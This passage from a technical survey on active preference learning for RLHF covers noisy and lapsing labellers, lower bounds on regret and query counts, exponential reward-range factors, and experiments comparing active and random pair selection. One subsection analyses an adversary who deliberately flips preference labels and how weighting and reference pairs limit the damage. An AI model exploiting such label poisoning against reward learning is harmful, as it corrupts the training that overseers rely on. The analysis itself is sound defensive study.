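using its current estimate of $\theta$ to calculate each $p_i$. They point out that earlier designs maximised only $\sum z_i z_i^\top$, which is based on a linear approximation and may not give the best selection. It also has no $\beta$ in it, so it can't distinguish between labellers. For a given pair, the full formula favours a labeller for whom $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4. That means $\beta = 12$ for a gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 2.4$ for a gap of 1. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, so the criterion targets an accurate reward model, not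 low regret while the learner is still asking.

All three methods model differences in care but assume that everyone judges by $\theta$, so they can rely on a careful labeller who is wrong. Suppose we have 100 questions to ask about a near-tie with $|z| = 1$, and can divide them between a labeller with $\beta = \lambda = 10$ and a less careful expert with $\beta = 4$ and $\lambda = 100$. A rule based on care alone sends all 100 questions to the first labeller, and the estimated gap then has a standard deviation of 0.10. By the earlier formula for dividing a budget, the best split is about six questions for this labeller and 94 for the expert, which halves the standard deviation to 0.05. Adding the variance $|z|^2/\lambda^2$ once for each labeller can therefore improve any of these methods.

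### Random lapses

Some wrong labels don't fit the model at any value of $\beta$. A labeller may click without reading in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, even when one option is plainly better. The response curve is then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta\,\vartheta\cdot z).$$

These lapses average out for a single pair, but they can cause lasting errors when a learner that ignores them estimates several weights at once. Suppose accuracy has weight 6, clarity has weight 3, $\beta$ is 1 and 10% of answers are lapses. The learner estimates each weight from pairs that differ by 1 in that feature alone. The labeller picks the more accurate draft 94.8% of the time and the clearer one 90.7% of the time, so the fitted weights are 2.9 and 2.3. Now suppose one draft is better by 0.4 in accuracy and another is better by 0.6 in clarity. Under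 the true weights, the first draft is better because its advantage is worth 2.4 and the second's is worth 1.8. The fitted weights favour the second draft, and more answers of the same kind don't correct this.

The remedy is to include $\varepsilon$ in the response curve. Reference pairs with an obvious answer can be used to estimate it, because almost every mistake on them is a lapse. If labellers get 5 in 100 of these pairs wrong, $\varepsilon$ is about 10%.

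### Deliberately flipped labels

An adversary can do more harm than random lapses by choosing which labels to flip. Di, He and Gu (2024) study this case in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, where at most $C$ labels are flipped over $T$ rounds. Their learner gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar pairs, because those answers move the estimate most. It gives an answer about a pair with uncertainty $u(z)$ the weight $\min(1, \alpha/u(z))$, for a constant $\alpha$.

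The elliptical potential lemma again gives the bound in outline. If the weights also enter $V_n$, one flipped label shifts the estimate by at most $\alpha/\kappa$, measured in the units of the confidence radius. All the flips together therefore add at most $\alpha C/\kappa$ to a radius of order $\sqrt d/\kappa$. Reducing the weights slows learning, but the uncertainties of all the pairs with reduced weight sum to at most order $d/\alpha$. With $\alpha = \sqrt d/C$, the radius only about doubles, and

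$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt T + dC}{\kappa}\right).$$

The regret bound therefore grows linearly with the number of flipped labels. Ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithms, for $d = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$ the bound is 1,000 without flips, 2,000 with 100 flips and 11,000 with 1,000. If every answer has full weight, the same argument gives an extra term of order $d\sqrt{CT}/\kappa$. With 100 flips this term is 10,000, equivalent to losing 1 in every round.

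The designer has to set $\alpha$ without knowing $C$. Allowing for $\sqrt T$ flips at most doubles the bound, and in this example it covers 100 flips, or 1% of the labels. If an adversary controls a fixed share of the labels, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound on regret per round levels off at a constant instead of falling towards zero. A learner with a query threshold also needs about four times as many questions when the radius doubles, because the threshold has to fall by half.

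This model doesn't cover an adversary who answers every question from one account, since all of that account's labels may be wrong. Reference pairs are a better defence, because they expose even a labeller who reverses every answer.

### Labellers whose standards change

People sometimes discover what they want while giving feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer such a person's true reward by watching them choose among options. The person makes mistakes at first because they are still learning. The observer sees only their choices, rather than comparisons.

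If a person's total regret after t rounds is at most $f(t)$ for every $t$, an observer who always assumes that the person's last choice was the best one loses at most $1 + f(T)$ over $T$ rounds. With $f(T) = 100$ over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 101. But the observer can't generally learn how good the other options are, because someone who has settled on a favourite no longer shows how much worse the alternatives are. For any estimation method, there is a person with low regret for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to $T$.

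The observer does better when the person keeps choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$, and the person's current estimates $\hat R_t$ approach the true rewards. The observer can then recover the reward differences from how often the person picks each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this when the largest error in $\hat R_t$ in each round, summed over all $T$ rounds, stays below a bound $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$.

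The same condition helps with comparisons. An error of size $e$ in each option's estimated reward changes a labeller's answer with probability at most $\beta e/2$. Over all rounds, the labeller's early errors in estimating rewards change at most $\beta f(T)/2$ answers on average. With $\beta = 1$ and $f(T) = \sqrt T$, this is at most 50 answers in 10,000 rounds, well within the number of flipped answers that Di, He and Gu's method can tolerate.

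Permanent changes in a user's standards need another approach, because the old labels reflect standards the user no longer holds. Suppose a user's weights change from (4, 2) to (2, 4) after 1,000 answers, and the learner then collects 100 more. A fit to all the answers gives roughly (3.8, 2.2), so the learner still delivers draft A, although the user now prefers B by 0.8. Giving old answers less weight would correct this, but would also discard useful data from users whose standards haven't changed.

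A designer can check for such a change by asking about the same pair again. With $\beta = 1$, this user's probability of preferring A to B falls from 0.55 to 0.31. About 63 answers before the change and 63 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

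## Limits that no algorithm can beat

The bounds so far have been upper bounds, which limit the regret or number of queries of one particular algorithm. A lower bound proves that every algorithm must incur at least a certain regret, or make at least a certain number of queries, on at least one problem. A designer can compare the two to see whether a very large upper bound is due to the difficulty of the problem or to a loose proof.

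### Two reward vectors that give nearly the same answers

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and two possible reward vectors. A is better by $\Delta$ under the first, and B is better by $\Delta$ under the second. The labeller knows which vector is true and has care $\beta$. If $\beta\Delta = 0.2$, the labeller picks A 55% of the time under the first vector and 45% of the time under the second, so a learner with only a few answers can't reliably tell which vector is true.

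The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast the answers separate the two cases. It is the average amount by which one answer raises the log-odds of the true case. With $v = \beta\Delta$ it equals $v\tanh(v/2)$, the quantity in Wald's equation, and it never exceeds $v^2/2$. After $n$ answers, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality states that any rule for choosing an option satisfies

$$P_1(\text{choose B}) + P_2(\text{choose A}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\exp\left(-n\,v\tanh\tfrac{v}{2}\right),$$

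where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities in the two cases. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rule. A learner that errs at most 5% of the time in each case therefore needs at least $\ln 5/(v\tanh(v/2))$ answers, or 81 for $v = 0.2$. The sequential test needs about 133, so this short argument comes within a factor of two of the true minimum.

The same inequality limits regret. Suppose the learner asks $n$ questions on average over $T$ rounds. Applying the inequality to the option it delivers in each round shows that its expected regret in one of the two cases is at least $(\Delta T/4)\exp(-n\beta^2\Delta^2/2)$. The most damaging gap is $1/(\beta\sqrt n)$, which gives

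$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \frac{0.15\,T}{\beta\sqrt n}.$$

Halving the worst-case regret therefore takes at least four times as many questions. With $\beta = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, it takes at least 230 questions to keep regret below 100 and at least 920 to keep it below 50. A majority vote over $n$ answers has a worst-case regret of about $0.34\,T/(\beta\sqrt n)$ after the vote, so for two options the simplest method is already close to the limit.

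If the labeller knows $\theta$ and the learner asks in every round, the minimum regret is $0.15\sqrt T/\beta$, or 15 over 10,000 rounds when $\beta = 1$. In the earlier worst case, with $\lambda = 10$, more answers could not reduce regret below 170.

For a fixed gap, turning the inequality around gives a minimum number of questions. A learner whose expected regret is at most $R$ in both cases needs

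$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(\Delta T/4R)}{v\tanh(v/2)} \;\approx\; \frac{2}{(\beta\Delta)^2}\ln\frac{\Delta T}{4R}.$$

For a gap of 0.2, $\beta = 1$ and $R = 10$, the minimum is 196 questions over 10,000 rounds and 427 over a million. This minimum grows with $\ln T$, but Ji and colleagues' cap on questions doesn't depend on $T$. The two results are compatible because the cap's regret guarantee may fail with a fixed probability $\delta$. Bounding the expected regret requires a $\delta$ of about $1/T$, which makes both the confidence radius and the cap grow with $\ln T$.

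### The published lower bounds

Saha and Gopalan's $\sqrt{dT}$ lower bound applies to linear rewards and at least $d^2$ rounds. They prove it by showing that a good algorithm for comparisons would also solve an ordinary bandit problem with numerical scores. Whenever the algorithm requests a comparison, the bandit learner tries both options and reports the one with the higher score as the winner. If the noise in each score follows a Gumbel distribution, the reported winners follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$ would then contradict a known limit for linear bandits.

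The two-vector argument gives the same rate directly. Divide the rounds into $d$ equal blocks, and let each block offer only two options, which differ by 1 in that block's feature. Answers from one block give no information about another, so each block adds at least $0.15\sqrt{T/d}$ to the regret, and the total is at least $0.15\sqrt{dT}$ for $\beta = 1$. In the worst case, each weight has size $\sqrt{d/T}$, so $\theta$ has length $d/\sqrt T$. Saha and Gopalan require this length to be at most 1, which holds exactly when $T \ge d^2$. For $d = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 48, while their $d\sqrt T$ upper bound was about 30,000 in the earlier calculation.

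Sekhari and colleagues prove limits for $K$ options without features. Every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. If an algorithm's regret never exceeds that order, there is also a problem with gap $\Delta = \sqrt{K/T}$ on which it must ask on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ questions, which is a constant fraction of all $T$ rounds. The condition on worst-case regret is necessary because a learner that always delivers option A without asking has no regret on problems where A is best. A second version fixes the gap $\Delta$ in advance. If an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem, then once $T$ is large its regret is of order at least $K/\Delta$ and the number of questions it asks is of order at least $K/\Delta^2$.

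The proof understates the difference between the two problems by a factor of two and replaces the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality with a stronger one that is false. Correcting both errors makes the gap-dependent bounds about eight times smaller, apart from a change inside the logarithm, but leaves their orders unchanged.

The table compares these limits with the upper bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithms. As before, $\rho$ is the confidence radius and $d_E$ the eluder dimension.

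| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, linear rewards | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{dT\ln K}/\kappa$ (Saha and Gopalan) | $\sqrt{\ln K}/\kappa$ |
| Regret, $K$ options | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT\rho^2}$ (AURORA) | $\rho$ |
| Regret, $K$ options, gap $\Delta$ | $K/\Delta$ | $K^2\rho^4 d_E/\Delta$ (AURORA) | $K\rho^4 d_E$ |
| Questions, $K$ options, gap $\Delta$ | $K/\Delta^2$ | $K^3\rho^6 d_E^2/\Delta^2$ (AURORA) | $K^2\rho^6 d_E^2$ |
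| Questions, linear rewards, gap $\Delta$ | $d/\Delta^2$ | $d^2/(\kappa^2\Delta^2)$ (repaired APPO) | $d/\kappa^2$ |

The upper and lower bounds on regret and the number of queries agree in their dependence on $T$ and $\Delta$, up to logarithms, but differ greatly in the other quantities. In the earlier example with ten options, $\rho^2 = 4{,}100$ and $d_E = 10$, the remaining factor in AURORA's query bound is about $7 \times 10^{14}$. For linear rewards, the bounds match only when the number of options is moderate. With $2^d$ options, $\ln K$ is proportional to $d$, so the upper bound returns to order $d\sqrt T$.

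The lower bound in the last row comes from the block argument with a fixed gap. For $d = 10$, a gap of 0.2, $\beta = 1$ and a million rounds, keeping regret below 100 takes at least 3,100 questions, while the threshold with a proven guarantee allowed 42 million.

### When the response curve is steep

None of these lower bounds contains $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the response curve. Many upper bounds contain $1/\kappa$ or $1/\kappa^2$, and both factors grow exponentially with $\beta D$, where $D$ is the largest difference in reward.

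| $\beta D$ | $\kappa$ | $1/\kappa$ | $1/\kappa^2$ | Worse option wins at the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million | 0.005% |

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose one of answers X and Y is worth 10 and the other 8, answer Z is worth 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the learner may only compare X or Y with Z, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000. By the two-vector argument, no method can identify the better one with 95% confidence from fewer than about 4,200 comparisons. Adding one unit of reward to both X and Y multiplies that number by about $e$. This limit applies when a designer must use a fixed set of old comparisons against a weak baseline, or needs to know the exact size of a large difference.

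If the learner can compare X directly with Y, the labeller picks the better one 88% of the time, and two or three answers are usually enough. Whether the learner needs exponentially many answers therefore depends on which pairs it compares.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exp(R_max) factor to the step in the standard proofs that converts an error in a predicted preference probability into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the response curve. They argue that the problem also affects the algorithms themselves if the current answer is compared with one from a weak policy, because the current answer then wins almost every time, even if it is far from the best.

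### How some exploration rules get stuck

Li and Yan base their lower bounds for earlier exploration methods on two examples. They measure loss with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the model before preference training. The penalty has strength $1/\eta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. (Li and Yan write $\beta$ for $1/\eta$.)

The first example concerns VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues. One option is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. VPO favours reward estimates that make its best policy look good relative to a fixed baseline policy, and in the example the baseline usually picks the good option. The learner starts with a uniform policy, so its first comparison leaves out the good option with probability 4/9. When this happens, VPO gives the good option the lowest possible estimate and at least one bad option the highest, $r_{\max}$. It draws both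 options for the next comparison from the resulting policy, so it keeps comparing the two bad options and never gets the answers it needs to correct its estimate of the good one.

With probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least 0.5 per round until about round $\tfrac12 e^{\eta r_{\max}}$. For $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan cite penalties of 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A penalty of 0.02 corresponds to $\eta = 50$, for which the losses last about $10^{21}$ rounds. The learner gets stuck because its own policy almost never offers the good option. Steep responses are not the cause, since the labeller would prefer that option only 73% of the time.

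The second example shows that drawing one option from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as XPO and SELM do, can also fail. The options are worth $r_{\max}$, $r_{\max} - 2$ and 0, and the reference policy picks each of the two good ones with probability $1/m$. Nearly every comparison is then between a good option and the worthless one. With a small constant probability, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round until round $m$ or round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$, whichever comes first. Here the flat part of the response curve causes the loss, as it does with X, Y and Z.

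### Replacing the exponential factor

Both groups remove the exponential factor by choosing better rivals. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals. Within each interval, rivals come from one fixed policy, and the learner tries to win against it as often as possible. The learned policy then supplies the rivals for the next interval.

The key lemma shows that when an answer is at most 1 unit better than its rival, the loss in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the loss in winning probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. The lemma doesn't cover larger gaps, but finding an answer more than 1 unit better allows the next rival to be stronger, and the limited range restricts how often this can happen. The number of samples needed for a good final policy therefore grows polynomially with the range. This answered a question from Xie and colleagues, who had conjectured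 that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

Li and Yan instead compare an option from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and direct their optimism at the difference between the two. Their regret bound has order

$$T^{(1+\eta)/(1+2\eta)}$$

times a polynomial in the number of options, the reward range and $\ln T$, provided that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour options that people clearly reject. The exponent is 2/3 for $\eta = 1$ and 0.505 for $\eta = 50$.

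Earlier bounds grow like $\sqrt T$ but have a factor that is exponential in $\eta r_{\max}$. For $\eta = 1$ and $r_{\max} = 10$, ignoring all other factors, they become smaller than the bound without the exponential factor only after about $10^{26}$ rounds. Li and Yan conjecture that any bound without this factor must grow faster than $\sqrt T$, but they have no proof.

Without a penalty, the new bound is of order $2{,}000\sqrt T$ for ten options and a range of 10. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below the largest possible loss only after 40,000 rounds. The theorem also covers only a single fixed set of options, with no prompts. Zhang et al. and Ben Yahmed et al. allow contexts and, for the regret without a penalty, confine the exponential factor to lower-order terms. None of the lower bounds above shows that those terms are necessary.

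### Regret with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

With the penalty, a policy's value is its average reward minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy picks each option with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\eta\,\theta\cdot x}.$$

In the running example, drafts A, B and C are worth 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 5$, the best penalised policy delivers A 73% of the time, B 27% and C 0.2%. Its penalised regret is zero, but its ordinary regret is 0.056 per round, or 560 over 10,000 rounds.

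The $\sqrt T$ lower bound doesn't apply to penalised regret. When two options differ in value by a small gap $\Delta$, the best penalised policy chooses each about half the time, so a learner that mistakes one for the other loses only about $\eta\Delta^2/2$ per round. At $\Delta = 1/\sqrt T$, the worst case for ordinary regret, the total loss over $T$ rounds is about $\eta/2$.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* uses this quadratic effect. In each round, the regret is at most $\eta$ times an average squared error in the estimated reward. The squared error falls like $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and the sum of $1/t$ grows only logarithmically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policies for any two reward estimates give each option probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. Data collected under old policies therefore remain useful for the current one, even without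 an exploration bonus. The factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ in the bound also comes from this argument. When the penalty is weak, the same paper obtains a better bound by adding optimism, but it depends on the eluder dimension. The earlier bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has both drawbacks, since it multiplies the eluder dimension and a logarithm by $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 1.2 million at $\eta = 5$.

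A designer can convert these bounds into bounds on ordinary regret, because the ordinary loss per round is at most the penalised loss plus $\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^*))/\eta$, where $x^*$ is the best option. With three drafts and a uniform reference, $\eta$ must be at least 11 to keep the added term below 0.1, and at $\eta = 11$ the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ is about 40 billion. Weakening the penalty enough to find the best option therefore brings back an exponential factor, this time in $\eta$.

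*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) bounds a different regret, one that omits the penalty, by a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Under its conditions, rewards are bounded and any positive loss exceeds a fixed minimum, which acts as a gap. The constant bound is compatible with the two-option lower bound if the learner receives an answer in every round and the regret excludes the rival's loss. The chance of delivering the worse option can then shrink exponentially, so the expected losses have a finite sum.

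### Why a careful labeller can worsen a printed bound

In many linear bounds, regret in the original reward units is proportional to $1/(\beta\kappa)$. The table shows this factor for reward differences of up to 5. It also shows the average number of answers needed, by Wald's formula, to identify the better of two options with 95% confidence when the gap between them is 0.2.

| Care $\beta$ | Factor $1/(\beta\kappa)$ in the bound | Answers needed for a gap of 0.2 |
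|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 1,470 |
| 1 | 150 | 133 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 34 |
| 5 | 14 billion | 6 |

According to the printed bound, the best of these four labellers is the one whose answers are closest to coin tosses. But in practice, the labeller with $\beta = 5$ needs only about 1/245 as many answers to settle the close pair. The bound gets worse as answers become less random only because, like the earlier query cap, it applies the flattest slope to every pair.

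The two-option lower bound instead falls in proportion to $1/\beta$. A designer choosing between labelling teams should therefore compare their error rates on close pairs, where the answers affect the decision, rather than bounds that contain $1/\kappa$.

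## Label savings measured in experiments

The proven limits on query counts run into the millions, so a team training a language model can't use them to estimate how many labels it will save by choosing which pairs to label. Experiments can measure the savings, but their results conflict. Some active methods have matched ordinary training with about a tenth of the labels, while a direct comparison from April 2026 found no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random.

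### How ADPO decides what to ask

Ji and colleagues turned their threshold rule into a practical method called Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO). It builds on DPO, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO instead derives a reward from the model's own probabilities. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $x$,

$$r(x) = b\,\left(\ln \pi(x \mid q) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid q)\right),$$

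where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, and $b$ is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

ADPO measures confidence in a pair by the margin $|r(x) - r(x')|$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 82% that the labeller will prefer the option with the higher $r$.

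1. The model computes the margin of every pair in a batch.
2. If the margin is below the threshold $\Gamma$, a labeller compares the two answers.
3. If the margin is higher, the model's own prediction becomes the label. This is called a pseudo-label.
4. The model takes one training step on the whole batch, treating both kinds of label alike.

The published formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and the query counts match these steps. Because $\Gamma$ now applies to confidence instead of uncertainty, raising $\Gamma$ leads to more queries. At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every margin is zero and the labeller sees every pair.

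The margin is a rough substitute for the uncertainty $u(z)$ in the theory. A small margin can mean that the model was trained on few relevant labels, or that the two answers are about equally good. The rule resembles the one by Dekel and colleagues, with a constant in place of $\rho\,u(z)$, and under both rules the learner keeps querying near-ties.

Pseudo-labels also risk reinforcing the model's confident mistakes, because each one strengthens a preference the model already predicts. The theoretical algorithm avoids this risk by not updating on rounds in which it doesn't query a label. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their regret analysis doesn't carry over to ADPO.

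### What ADPO saved

The experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and used about 62,000 prompts with two answers each. The table below lists the average score over six benchmarks and separate scores for two of them: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | $\Gamma$ | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8k |
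|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all pairs | | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| ADPO | 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 | 47.56 | 24.41 |
| ADPO | 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO | 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 0.8 | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |
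| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 1.2 | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |

With $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO scored 0.35 points higher than DPO while using 52% of the labels, but the table provides little evidence that the choice of questions helped. Ordinary DPO made 96% of its improvement in the first 35,700 labels, so a team could have saved 42% of the labels just by stopping early. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO used more labels than the early-stopped DPO run and scored lower. The pseudo-labels therefore seem to account for the gain. A useful control would have been to label 32,000 randomly chosen pairs and give the rest pseudo-labels.

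ADPO's higher average also depends entirely on TruthfulQA. Over the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 61.70 and full DPO averages 62.01. With only 16,000 labels, the GSM8k score falls well below its level before preference training. The threshold $\Gamma = 1.5$ was the best of four tested on the same benchmarks used to measure the result, and each setting has only one score, so part of the 0.35-point difference may be luck.

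Ji and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, but the labels probably came from a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback, the preference data behind the Zephyr models, as synthetic data that a model scored. All the labels existed before the experiment, so the query count is the number of labels that training used, and the experiment saved no labelling work.

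### Early results in favour of active selection

Two other studies from 2024 reported larger savings. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) let the learner choose the prompt as well as the pair, always taking the most uncertain combination. They also proved that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, 9,999 of 10,000 prompts have the feature difference (1, 0) and one has $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true reward vector points in the direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first answer is better for every prompt. A learner that asks about 100 random prompts will almost certainly miss the unusual one. It then fits a reward vector along (1, 0) and picks the wrong answer for that prompt, at a loss of 9.2.

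The theorem is about the loss on the worst prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is below 0.001. The result is therefore a reason to look for rare prompts where a mistake would be serious, but it doesn't show that random selection leads to high average regret.

In the first experiment by Das and colleagues, GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the labeller. A reward model trained on 250 actively chosen pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The second experiment used gemma-2b on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. The actively trained model won 60% of comparisons against the randomly trained one. However, they built this training set to show the value of careful selection, and near-ties made up 56% of it, compared with 43%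 of the pairs they drew it from.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of posterior sampling at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers. The reward model included an ensemble of ten small networks. Posterior sampling drew two of these networks at random and compared the candidates that each scored highest, while the baseline compared two random answers from Gemini Nano. A simulated Bradley-Terry labeller, built on the larger Gemini Pro, chose the preferred answer in each pair. The baseline needed 30,000 queries to reach a level of performance that posterior sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

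The set-up favours active selection because the final system delivers whichever of 100 candidate answers has the highest estimated reward. A random pair contains the best candidate only 2% of the time, so random questions provide little information about how the top answers compare. Among active methods, asking about the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked very well at first but later fell far behind posterior sampling, possibly because it kept refining estimates for answers that were already clearly poor.

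Uncertainty estimates also helped the learner correct its mistakes. For one prompt, the simulated labeller preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. A learner with a single reward estimate ended up ranking the second answer higher. The ensemble also ranked the second higher at times, but its confidence interval still included the possibility that the first was better, and after 40,000 queries it ranked the two correctly.

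### Active against random selection in 2026

The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A simulated Bradley-Terry labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preferences. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that projection extends a fitted curve far beyond the data.

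Choosing which questions to ask accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The offline baseline compared answers from the original model throughout, whereas the new method kept updating the model and compared its latest answers. The new method also used a small change to the training signal that prevented performance from collapsing. A fairer baseline in the same paper had both advantages but picked two of 16 answers at random, while the new method picked the pair on which the predictions of an ensemble of 100 networks differed most. This baseline did much better than offline training, and the new method did better still.

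Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules more directly. Thirty open models answered each prompt, each rule selected two of the answers, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO. The table shows each trained model's average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the improvement of a reward model trained on the same data.

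| Selection rule | Gain from DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Posterior sampling with two draws | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best answer under one draw, worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Answers from a large and a small model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. Posterior sampling did significantly worse than random selection on both measures. It found good answers, as intended, but paired them with each other, and DPO learned little from such similar pairs. The two rules that select pairs with large gaps did much better, outperforming random selection with 60,000 labelled pairs while using only 5,000 to 10,000.

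The regret bounds concern the answers a learner delivers, not the quality of a dataset for training another model, so these results don't contradict them. But the results show that a rule designed for low regret can be a poor way to build a dataset. The best rule also depends on the training algorithm. Random selection and posterior sampling did very well with two alternatives to DPO, though only on large datasets. With DPO itself, the rule in the last row scored highest. It needs no labels because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. An active method should therefore have to beat this label-free rule too, at least in common domains.

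The clearest negative result is from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared random selection with an active rule at the same labelling budget, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept generating new answers during training. The labellers were three reward models and several versions of GPT-5. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest margins. (ADPO does the opposite and asks about the smallest margins.)

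Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, one model did worse under active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs.

The study did find one benefit of active selection. When gemma-2b learned to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes caused its general abilities to collapse. With one of the reward models as the labeller, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points between runs, but barely changed under active selection. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. The study tested only one active rule and no large models, so it doesn't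 rule out label savings with other rules or larger models.

Active selection beat random selection in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which used labels for the individual steps of a solution instead of comparisons between answers. With the same annotator and 256,000 items in each group, the model trained on actively selected items was consistently better at finding errors. Together, the experiments suggest that selection helps most when the pool contains many items of very different value and the rule selects items that the training method can use. When the pool is a handful of similar answers from one model, random selection is probably good enough.

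### What the theory assumes and these systems lack

The threshold guarantee assumes that each answer has a fixed feature vector. Training the language model changes these vectors, so earlier questions may no longer cover the directions that matter. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the language model and training only the small networks on top, but most teams want to train the whole model.

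Even when the features are fixed, there may be too many of them for the query bound to be useful. The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 features. For $d = 4{,}000$ and a threshold of 0.1, the elliptical potential lemma gives a bound of nearly 6 million questions, about 95 times the number of pairs in the ADPO experiment.

None of these systems has a proven confidence radius $\rho$ either. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and ADPO uses a margin with no interval. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same answers and share most of their structure, so they can all make the same mistake while the standard deviation stays small.

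Most guarantees on query counts assume that the true reward is linear, or at least belongs to a known class of functions. If no reward in the class fits the labeller's preferences, the estimate can settle on a wrong ranking, however many questions the learner asks. Networks on top of a language model are more flexible than a linear function, but nobody has shown that they can represent the true reward.

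The labellers in these experiments, by contrast, are better than the theory requires. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues each used the same simulator to answer the questions and to judge the final model, so the labeller counts as perfectly knowledgeable even if it models people poorly. The first simulator was far from perfectly careful, giving the same answer twice only 62% of the time, and it agreed with real human choices about helpfulness only 75.5% of the time. The reported savings therefore account for careless answers but not for a labeller's lack of knowledge.

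### Checks for a team's own trial

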